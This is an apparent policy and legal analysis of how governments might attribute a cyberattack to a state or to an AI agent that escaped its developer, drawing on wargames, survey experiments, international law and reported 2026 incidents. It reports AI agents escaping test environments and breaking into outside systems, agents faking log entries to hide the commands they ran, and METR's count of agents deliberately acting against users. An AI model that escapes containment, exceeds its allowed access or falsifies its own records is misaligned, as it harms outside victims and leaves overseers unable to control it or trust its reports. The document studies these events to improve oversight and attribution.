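- weapons against a rogue agent, with suggestions ranging from cutting off one data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics
- a private channel to China, set up before any crisis

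The players' disagreement over China is the most solid result, because it follows from the policies and would probably arise with any group of officials. Their other reactions are harder to generalise from. They knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they were probably quicker to suspect an AI than real ministers would be. RAND also told them who was responsible after one turn, so nobody had to choose a policy during months of doubt or decide whether a foreign government that blamed its AI was lying.

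### Players who did not ask about intent

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes three games that the think tank CSIS ran with senior people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The players again acted as cabinet members after a cyberattack on the United States, but this time a foreign state was the main suspect throughout.

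| Suspect | The attack | How sure players could be | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A winter blackout that indirectly caused a few deaths, during a new offensive in Ukraine | Very unsure: two security firms disagreed, and US intelligence had no answer yet | They split over whether to accuse Russia before they were certain |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago that made thousands ill and killed some, while China was isolating Taiwan | Unsure: US intelligence blamed China with low confidence | They concentrated on Taiwan and debated a cyberattack in return |
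| Iran | A breach of the Hoover Dam that killed thousands, during renewed fighting in the Middle East | Sure: US intelligence blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards with high confidence | They called for military strikes at once |

In the Russia game, one player thought the government should be "willing to jump the gun" and name Russia publicly. Others thought they could do little until they knew who was responsible. Players worried that a long wait would encourage Russia to attack again, but doubted that allies would support using force without proof.

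Players in the Iran game may have been more aggressive and called for strikes because they were certain who was responsible, because the attack killed far more people, or because Iran is a much weaker opponent than Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge these other explanations and want to run more games that change one thing at a time.

The China game is more informative about how suspicion works. The intelligence was weak, yet the crisis over Taiwan seemed to make players less likely to question who had poisoned the water. One player warned that the attack might not be Chinese and that it was too early to respond. Otherwise, players relied heavily on the timing when they should have relied on evidence, as American officials had in 1998 when they suspected Iraq of the break-ins at the Pentagon. Players said "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times, so the supposed motive got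 much more attention than the attack.

Players did not ask whether the attacker had intended the harm, which surprised the organisers. When asked, most players in all three games said intent did not matter. The player acting as head of the National Security Agency did wonder whether China had only wanted to make people ill, but another replied that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die.

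RAND's players, by contrast, badly wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. The difference probably comes from who the suspects were. Players can try to deter an attacker whatever its intent if the only suspects are hostile states. But if one suspect is an AI that nobody controls, they need to know what happened to tell whether China is an enemy or a partner.

This suggests that Norvia might have little sympathy for a Kestrian claim of an accident if many people had died, even if its ministers believed the claim. The argument about lye would be unfair to the operator of an escaped agent, though, because the operator would not have known that the agent was attacking anyone. Norvia could still accuse the operator of carelessness, which deserves a different response.

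### When the model is a national champion

Kestria's ministers would have their own reasons to avoid finding out what happened. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer.

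The officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, but they struggled to decide what to do about the developer. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it and damaging a company the country had invested in. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

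In the second turn, someone released an open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

These officials only had to admit that criminals had misused a model. A government would probably find it harder to admit that a model it had paid for had closed a foreign port on its own, especially if the government could ask only the developer about it. The exercises cannot show how many governments would fail to admit it for that reason. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, quickly reported its own agents' actions against outsiders, but those agents had done little lasting harm, and Britain was not in a dispute with the people affected.

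### What the public will support

Public anger can make a government more willing to accuse someone on weak evidence. Political scientists measure what people want with survey experiments, in which they give groups slightly different versions of the same story and compare the answers.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They described the experiment in Good Authority before publishing the full study in 2019. Each person read about a cyberattack, air strikes or a nuclear attack on American infrastructure, with varying levels of damage. When the attack had killed thousands of people, 42% supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

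Since the number of deaths was similar, people must have been reacting to the method of attack. Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons why the method mattered. People may not be able to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. They may know that the attacker is harder to identify, or they may find a cyberattack less frightening because there are no bombs to see.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) tested one of those reasons in *Responding to Uncertainty*. Their experiment varied the type of attack, the damage, how long the attack went undiscovered and how certain the government was about the attacker. People were less willing to support retaliation when the attack was discovered late or the attribution was uncertain, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. The public's relative patience after cyberattacks may therefore come largely from the attacks' secrecy rather than the use of computers.

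This is encouraging for Norvia because it suggests voters might accept a delay if ministers explained how unsure they were. But survey respondents read one short text that states the level of certainty. In a real crisis they would also read news reports, which can leave out an investigator's caveats within a day, as happened with Google's.

Politicians can also make an attribution more or less convincing. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, an earlier American experiment by Kreps and Das, found more support for retaliation when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. If Norvia's opposition leaders saw the secret evidence and disagreed with the ministers, the public would probably be slower to support a counter-attack. Ministers might see the delay as an obstacle, but it would also protect Norvia against a hasty mistake.

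Researchers disagree about how much the damage matters. Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied many features of an attack at once and found that Americans supported answering a cyberattack with a similar one, but wanted to go further as deaths and economic losses rose. Respondents also wanted harsher retaliation if the culprits were terrorists or a state. Perhaps the damage affects how harshly people want to retaliate more than whether they want to retaliate at all.

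In a 2018 article for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, researchers who had run a series of war games and survey experiments concluded that cyber operations may moderate international crises. But people may be less restrained when a real attack has cut off their power than they are in a game or survey.

### Attacks that the sponsor can deny

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on attacks whose sponsor is fairly obvious but can still deny involvement. In it, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attackers were either the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and they used either weapons or a cyberattack. Each cadet then chose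 a response from a list that ran from doing nothing to a military strike on a state.

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from hitting a proxy to hitting the state behind it. By that measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. But cadets responded more mildly to deniable attacks overall. After an attack by the Iranian army, 27% wanted a military strike on Iran, compared with 7% after an attack by insurgents Iran sponsored, although 71% of the cadets who read the insurgent version thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

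The gap between 40.7% and 5.0% is smaller than it looks. A physical strike on the insurgents counts as escalation if they had launched a cyberattack, but as a proportionate reply if they had used weapons, and some cadets may have wanted to send soldiers in either case. There are also fewer ways to escalate after an armed attack. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by insurgents sponsored by Iran, 54% escalated, against 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% did, against 29% by chance. The pattern is therefore real, but the tendency to escalate after a cyberattack is only modestly stronger than chance.

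This is consistent with the 2023 experiment. A hidden attack may reduce people's desire for revenge and still draw a response stronger than the attack, because the attack was small.

If misattribution is the concern, the cadets' guesses are the most worrying result. Of the 245 who read about insurgents with no stated sponsor, 104 thought that no state supported the group. Most of the others picked a country, with 44 naming Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. The story gave them almost no evidence except that the attackers had crossed a border. Fortunately, only 8% of these 245 cadets chose to retaliate against the suspected state, while 72% chose the insurgents.

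One cadet who had read about the sponsored insurgents explained that the United States could not necessarily prove the link to Iran, so it would seem to be in the wrong if it attacked Iran, but it could attack the insurgents. Norvia might not have a similar option. If an AI agent had acted by itself, there would be no gang to punish, and the only targets left for an angry government would be a laboratory, its owners and the Kestrian state.

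Cadets may react differently from ministers, and earlier research has found them more hawkish than civilians. But they learn about cyber operations and escalation, and many will soon be officers who advise on small responses in the field. The behavior of real governments is somewhat reassuring. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a study by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, which found that states tend to look for ways to save face and avoid escalation after cyberattacks, even when they are confident they know who was responsible.

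### Would people believe an accident?

No one in these games and surveys had to judge a foreign government's claim that its AI had acted alone. Researchers have studied AI mistakes by a country's own forces. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, varying how much of the work the AI did and measuring how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. But people may judge their own soldiers much more kindly than a rival's laboratory.

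Kenneth Payne's simulation at King's College London is closer to Norvia's problem in one respect, because players could not tell whether an opponent's move was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* quotes a description of the simulation, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that three AI models played 21 games and threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of them. Because the players were AI models, these results don't show what cabinet ministers would do.

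Researchers could use Payne's hidden accidents in a game with officials. The game would need many more players than the CSIS games, perhaps on the scale of the 580 who played a crisis game in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which tested whether uncertainty about technology leads to escalation or restraint. Surveys could test the public more cheaply. Every respondent would read that a port had closed. Some would then read that a neighbouring state had ordered the closure, some that the state had lost control of an AI agent, and some that the state claimed to have lost control of one but investigators doubted it.

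## When is a state legally responsible for what an AI did?

Voters and ministers may react very differently to an attack than to an accident, but in law, who ran the agent can matter more than whether anyone intended the harm. Norvia's lawyers would have to show that closing the port was an act of the Kestrian state and that it broke an obligation Kestria owed to Norvia. If they succeed, Kestria must stop any ongoing attack and repair or compensate for the damage, and Norvia may respond in ways that would otherwise be illegal.

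The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in articles it adopted in 2001 and published with a commentary. Governments and courts treat most of the articles as customary law, even though the articles are not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they follow it and accept it as binding.

### Which acts count as the state's

Under Article 4, anything a state's own bodies do in their official capacity is an act of the state. These bodies include the army, courts, regional governments and junior officials.

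Under Article 7, this remains true even if the official disobeyed orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers took a Frenchman to a barracks and shot him after failing to extort money from him. A French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means it gave them. Spain had explained in 1898 that without such a rule, in most cases "there would be no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. So once Norvia has shown that Kestria's military ran the agent, it does not need to find the order to show that the act was Kestria's.

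The actions of private people are generally not acts of the state. Article 8 makes an exception if they were acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Article 11 covers acts that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the seizure was not initially Iran's act, but became one when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. Merely admitting that something happened, or praising it, is usually not enough. Kestria's ambassador could therefore say that an agent had escaped from a Kestrian company, and apologise, without making the break-in Kestria's act. Saying "We accept full responsibility" would be riskier, because the commentary allows a state to adopt conduct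 even if it tried to prevent it and deeply regretted it.

### How much control is enough?

Courts have disagreed about what "control" means in Article 8. In the 1980s the United States financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own support and for some operations, but not for everything the contras did. For the United States to be responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

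In the Tadić case in 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict for an organised armed group. It required only "overall control", meaning that the state had helped to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying and equipping it. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide whether the war counted as international, not whether a state was responsible.

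The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, in a case where Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the genocide by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. The court kept the "effective control" test and said that "overall control" stretched state responsibility too far. It held that the killings were not Serbia's acts, but that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent them.

Suppose Kestria's intelligence service helps a gang plan its hacking campaigns, and the gang's agent closes Norvia's port. If overall control were enough, Norvia might not have to show who chose the port. Under effective control, it would need evidence that Kestria controlled that particular operation. A state would probably not be responsible for the hackers' actions if its spy agency only bought stolen data without asking how they got it, or if it merely sheltered them. Kestria could therefore sponsor an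 attack, by funding or sheltering the hackers, without being legally responsible for it.

AI agents make effective control harder to prove, because an attack run by fewer people leaves fewer orders for Norvia's spies to intercept.

### Four agents from Kestria

The clearest case is an AI agent that Kestria's military sends to copy shipping records but that destroys them instead. Most lawyers would treat the destruction as Kestria's act, because the armed forces are part of the state and the agent's disobedience doesn't excuse the state. The original order may still affect whether Kestria broke a particular rule.

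If the agent escaped from a private laboratory that was running its own test, the break-in is not Kestria's act. The incidents of July 2026 show how much this depends on who employs the testers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a private company, so their actions were not acts of the United States. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so Britain would be responsible for what the Institute's agents did to outsiders if they broke an international obligation. They did so little lasting harm that they may not have broken one.

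Criminals who download a Kestrian model and use it to wipe Norvia's records act on their own behalf. Kestria is not responsible just because the model was made there, just as a country is not responsible for a robbery because it made the getaway car. But if a Kestrian agency instructed the criminals to attack the port, Article 8 makes the attack Kestria's act, whichever country's model they used.

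A laboratory that the state funds or directs is the hardest case. Funding or ownership alone does not make the state responsible. When Iran's state oil company seized property, a claims tribunal did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals held a government responsible where it had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

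Suppose Kestria's defence ministry pays a laboratory to test hacking agents, and one gets out and commits a break-in that the ministry did not order. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. Lawyers would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. If the ministry had effective control of the test, Kestria would be responsible even if the laboratory had ignored some of the ministry's instructions. The laboratory could also fall under Article 5, which covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to do government work, such as a security firm running a prison. The state is responsible when such a body disobeys instructions, just as it is when a soldier does.

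Whether the same accident counts as Kestria's act therefore depends on who ran the test and under what contract. This gives a government some reason to leave its riskiest tests to contractors.

### Is an agent more like a soldier or a missile?

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent's unexpected act counts as the state's act, even when the state clearly ran the agent. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the principle that a state can act only through people. If an agent chooses its own steps, its operator may have done nothing that caused the harm. Boutin therefore looks for the human conduct in the earlier decision to use the system. For example, the person at the controls of an air-defence weapon in automatic mode may have only moments to cancel a shot, so the relevant choice was made by whoever switched the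 system on and set its limits. Other lawyers see no need to look for an earlier decision, because whatever an army does with its equipment is the army's act. The state is responsible under both views.

An agent that escapes from a test is harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody decided to use it against anyone. The closest human conduct is the decision to run the test and how carefully people sealed it. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of cause, which are whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct and whether the link between them was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. An escape in 2024 might not have been foreseeable enough, but a government that now tests hacking agents without cutting them off from the internet would struggle to call an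 escape unforeseeable.

Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, warned of decentralised AI systems that would act online without direction from their creators, and whose attacks might be impossible to attribute legally to a person or a state. That is a fair worry when nobody can find a system's creator, though the problem is then mainly a lack of evidence. Boutin considers a more extreme future in which a military AI is so independent that its acts cannot be traced to any human choice. Lawyers could then treat the AI itself as an agent of the state and apply the rule on disobedience to it. Boutin is wary of this because it would imply that software has something like legal personality, and would prefer to keep people in control.

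Whether a lawyer compares an AI agent to a disobedient soldier or a faulty missile affects the next question, which is whether the state broke a rule. If the agent is like a disobedient soldier, its conduct counts as the state's own, including anything it did on purpose. If it is like a faulty missile, the state may have acted unintentionally. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, and India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Few people would doubt that India was responsible for the missile, but it is much less clear that India broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

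According to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), most writers think that a state breaks that ban only if it intended to use force. In the most common version of this view, the state must have meant to use force against the country it hit. A spying operation that accidentally wiped another country's critical data, which is almost exactly what Kestria's record-copying agent did, would not break the ban.

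Buchan disagrees, arguing that a state should answer for forcible effects whether or not it was at fault. Writers on the other side point out that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 outlawed war as a tool of policy, which implies intention. Buchan replies that the UN Charter bans "force", a wider idea than war. The writers on the other side also note that a threat of force requires intention. The reply is that a threat and a use of force are different acts, even though the same sentence of the Charter bans both.

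If Buchan is right, Kestria would gain much less by claiming that its AI had escaped if it had in fact attacked deliberately, because Norvia would not have to prove what Kestria intended. The drawback is that an honest accident could count as one of the gravest wrongs in international law, though Buchan excludes minor incidents.

Wiping a port's records may not count as "force". A growing number of states accept that damage to data and computer systems can qualify if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. A few would include severe economic harm, though Buchan would not. Norvia might do better to argue that Kestria had violated its sovereignty, a claim that requires less damage. But Britain denies that sovereignty by itself is a rule a cyber operation can break.

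### Must a state stop an attack it did not launch?

If an escaped private agent's actions do not legally count as Kestria's, Norvia can still argue that Kestria failed in its duty to take reasonable steps to stop the agent. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence".

In the leading case, the court never identified who caused the harm. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid them but could not prove it. In 1949 the ICJ still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It added that controlling a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there, but that judges may rely more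 than usual on circumstantial evidence because the victim cannot investigate on another state's land.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say that it does. Britain, the United States and Israel have said that states have not yet established such a binding rule for cyber operations. They point to norms that experts from 20 governments agreed in 2015, which include a version of the duty but describe it as voluntary. Supporters answer that the Corfu rule is general and needs no special version for computers. The United States is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the disagreement would matter in the cases where an agent was most likely to escape.

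Those who accept the duty still have to settle what a state must know. The US government could hardly have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, since OpenAI itself did not. Some lawyers would also hold a state responsible if it should have known about an attack, but even they generally do not expect a government to monitor every computer in the country.

If Norvia calls Kestria on Monday morning and says which server the agent is using, Kestria can no longer plead ignorance. If Kestria accepts the duty, it must then do what it reasonably can to stop the agent. If it does nothing for a week, Norvia has a claim against it for failing to act, regardless of who started the agent. The claim would not cover the break-in itself. Notifying Kestria is therefore useful even if Norvia suspects it, since Kestria would have to respond whether or not it was guilty.

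### What a mistake costs

A countermeasure is lawful only against a state that has broken its obligations. A state that takes one "acts at its peril", according to *Countermeasures*, a chapter of UN commentary on the same articles. If Norvia disables a Kestrian network and turns out to be wrong about Kestria's breach, Norvia has broken the law, however careful its analysts were. Norvia may owe compensation, and Kestria may be entitled to take countermeasures of its own.

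Even if Norvia is right about Kestria, any countermeasure must aim to make Kestria stop or repair the damage, not to punish it. Norvia must first demand that Kestria comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that states dispute how far these conditions bind everyone, because they were a difficult compromise between preventing abuse and letting injured states defend their rights. Britain, for instance, does not accept that it must always give warning before responding to a covert cyber operation.

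Norvia has other options, and they differ in how much it must know:

| Response | What Norvia must be right about | Main limits | If Kestria was not behind the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cutting aid | Nothing, in law | Must not break a treaty or other obligation | Norvia owes Kestria an apology but has done nothing illegal |
| Countermeasure, such as disabling a government network | Kestria broke an obligation to Norvia | No force; proportionate; reversible if possible | Norvia has broken the law |
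| Plea of necessity, such as disabling the server the agent is using | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, with no other way to avert it | Must not seriously harm an essential interest of Kestria's | The plea can still succeed, because it does not require a guilty state |
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack on Norvia | Necessary and proportionate; Norvia must report it to the UN Security Council | Norvia has used force illegally, and Kestria may be entitled to defend itself |

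Necessity best fits the case of an escaped agent, because it would let Norvia act before knowing whose agent it was. But its conditions are deliberately hard to meet. Norvia could not use necessity to punish anyone, and probably could not use it at all once the cranes were moving again. Expelling diplomats is the safest response while the evidence is weak, but it would not stop the agent.

Self-defence has the strictest conditions. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reserved the right for the gravest uses of force, and closing a port for a few days without casualties would almost certainly not qualify. The United States holds more broadly that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can invoke it against private attackers when no state is responsible for them.

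A case from the Iran-Iraq War shows how a court handles doubt about who carried out an attack. In October 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and the following April an American frigate struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran each time and attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. In 2003 the ICJ ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile, and called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", so the attacks on the platforms were not self-defence. Iran still received no compensation, because it had sued under a trade treaty that the court found the United States had not broken. If analysts thought Kestria was 51% likely to be guilty, that would fall far short of the proof this court required.

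Under the 2015 norms, states should also consider all relevant information about an incident before reaching a conclusion, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage. The same experts wrote that states should substantiate accusations of wrongdoing. None of this is binding, and Britain, the United States, France and Germany have said that international law does not oblige a government to publish its evidence. Norvia could therefore lawfully accuse Kestria without showing anyone its evidence, but it would need evidence it was willing to show if Kestria took the matter to court.

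### Courts and regulators after the 2026 incidents

A victim that cannot hold a state responsible may still be able to pursue the company. In the United States, prosecutors would have to apply a hacking law written for people to an escaped agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable under a provision on recklessly causing damage if it switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. But the provision still requires somebody to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. The paper cites the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across American networks in 1988, but Morris had released it on purpose. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a criminal case would succeed, but adds that companies will find it harder to call the next incident unforeseeable (Tech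 Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

Civil plaintiffs need not prove that anyone meant to hack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. California wants penalties and, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a court order making the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. In Europe, the law firm HSF Kramer notes that developers of the most capable general-purpose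 models must report serious incidents to regulators, but that the European Commission could enforce this only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

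## What would help governments reach the right answer and be believed?

A regulator can take months over a case like OpenAI's, but Norvia's ministers want to know by Monday evening who closed their port. If Kestria did it, Norvia will have to convince allies whose support it needs and who would rather not quarrel with Kestria. If a Kestrian agent escaped by accident, Kestria has to persuade Norvia that it was an accident. Quick access to a developer's records would help Norvia find the truth, but it would not persuade a government that thinks the developer is lying.

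### Keeping records that can answer the question

A developer can search only the records it has kept. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in in August, and a company that deleted its records after six months would have had no records of it left by then. The EU's AI Act sets six months as the minimum for keeping the automatic logs of systems it classes as high-risk.

Records also need to include the time of each action. The records OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it did anything in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits of the investigation, so Wijk's team devised a way to estimate them. Norvia would need the times early, because they could show that the actions in a session at a developer matched those in a break-in at a port, minute by minute.

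About 7% of the records contained faked entries, which showed one command while the agent ran another. Wijk's team found only small, obvious tests of the trick, but could not rule out subtler ones. Developers could prevent much of this faking by recording an agent's actions from a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

Norvia also has to find the right developer. Covino and colleagues recommend a common format for alerts about AI agents, and an exchange where the large model and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt hacking agents. Norvia might then find the agent's host by sending one message on Sunday night listing the stolen password, the server and the times, unless the agent ran on an open-weight model.

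### Who has to report what

Few rules oblige a developer to tell anyone that its agent has escaped.

| Where | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No reports on incidents involving a company's internal models | Cooperation under Executive Order 14409, which covers models before a planned release |
| US states | California: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours, from January 2027. Illinois also has a law | Anything below the legal thresholds |
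| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay | A code of practice that sets deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| UK | Operators of essential services, including large ports, must report serious disruption within 72 hours | Developers' cooperation with the AI Security Institute |
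| China | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents, usually within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | Safety commitments that leading AI companies signed in 2024 |

The British and Chinese reporting duties fall mainly on the victim, so officials would learn that a port had stopped but not whose agent had stopped it. California's law covers developers, but it counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. Covino and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face probably fell below the thresholds of all three state laws, which require little more than a summary anyway. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require disclosure of significant incidents, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026).

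A legal deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware of it. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day, so even a two-day limit would not have sped up the announcement. Under a five-day limit, however, Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in by about 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email of 10 September.

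Reports would also help analysts estimate how often accidents happen. Without that estimate, they may blame a state for too many incidents or too few. The best public count comes from METR, which documented 44 cases in which agents at large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. That count relies on information that four companies chose to share, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by CNAS, thinks companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays inside their own systems. But smaller failures usually lead up to a port closure, and companies can keep those quiet most easily.

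### People who can read the evidence

Governments need people who can understand the records once they arrive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main source of expertise on advanced models, has about $10 million a year. CNAS puts the budget of the UK AI Security Institute at about $88 million. Wijk's team used roughly $400,000 of computing in six days. Spending that much on a single incident would take 4% of the American centre's annual budget.

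The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents analyse it. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. A government in Norvia's position should therefore arrange access to several models in advance, preferably including one from a country with no stake in the dispute.

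It should also make sure that those models will not refuse the work. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used after American models refused. Covino and colleagues want the US government to give its agencies and operators of critical infrastructure special access to the strongest hacking-capable models.

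### Warnings agreed beforehand

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have failed. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases where several signs appear together and cause measurable harm. The July attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place because it began in a controlled test and ended on another company's live systems. Two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about the level, so they should try the scale on past cases first.

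For attribution, the date of a warning can matter more than its level. If a Kestrian laboratory had reported, three weeks before the port closed, that its agents were getting onto the internet, Norvia would find the accident story much easier to believe, because the report would have come before Kestria needed an excuse. A state planning an attack could file a false warning in advance, but the warning would give everyone a reason to inspect the laboratory.

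### Proving an accident without opening the laboratory

Suppose the agent really did escape and Kestria wants to prove it without publishing its logs or handing them to Norvia's spies. The two governments could instead agree on an outside inspector, who might work like this:

1. Kestria copies all the relevant logs and computes a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. It gives Norvia the code that day.
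2. Norvia tells the inspector some unpublished details of the break-in, such as the name of a file the agent moved. The inspector checks that they appear in the logs.
3. The inspector reads the agent's instructions and sees what Kestrian staff did during the thirty hours.
4. The inspector picks other sessions at random to see whether any records are missing.
5. The inspector reports only the answers to questions that both governments agreed on beforehand.

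Parts of this have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment and put away papers before an inspection, and inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. Wijk and colleagues checked OpenAI's records for gaps by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

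The second step shows that Kestria ran the agent, but a guilty Kestria could show that just as easily. The proof of innocence has to come from the third step, because the record of a deliberate attack would contain an order that Kestria would have to remove or rewrite to look innocent. The fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the logs after Kestria sealed them, so Kestria could have forged them on Sunday and sealed them on Monday.

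Daily sealing would be stronger, because the laboratory would have to commit to its logs before anyone knew which day would matter. In the example of the stolen naval files, analysts thought a staged attack would come with convincing logs 20% of the time, and they put the probability of an accident at 0.80. If daily sealing cut the 20% to 5%, that probability would rise to about 0.94.

An officer who wanted the port closed could also have left a test unsealed on purpose and written nothing down. The inspector could not rule that out from logs and would need to question staff separately. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for AI developers' employees to report problems. A foreign government would have more reason to believe a laboratory whose staff could safely contradict it.

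### What the inspection at OpenAI showed

Wijk and colleagues' work at OpenAI is the closest thing to a trial of such an inspection. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and published on 26 August. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to examine more data, and both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. Norvia should therefore expect an inspector's first answer to change.

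OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry covered and supplied the records. It could cut material from the report, but the investigators could say whether the cuts had affected their conclusions. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings.

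These terms were reasonable for a company that had already confessed. They would be too weak for a suspect, which could hand over only the records that supported its story, so Norvia's inspector would have to run the searches. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, and The Decoder reports that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Much of that work is for explaining why a model misbehaves, but Norvia mainly needs to know whether anybody asked for the harm, and a narrower inquiry could answer that sooner.

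Attackers also target inspectors. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. So Kestria would have good reason to insist that the inspector read the logs in Kestria and take no copies away.

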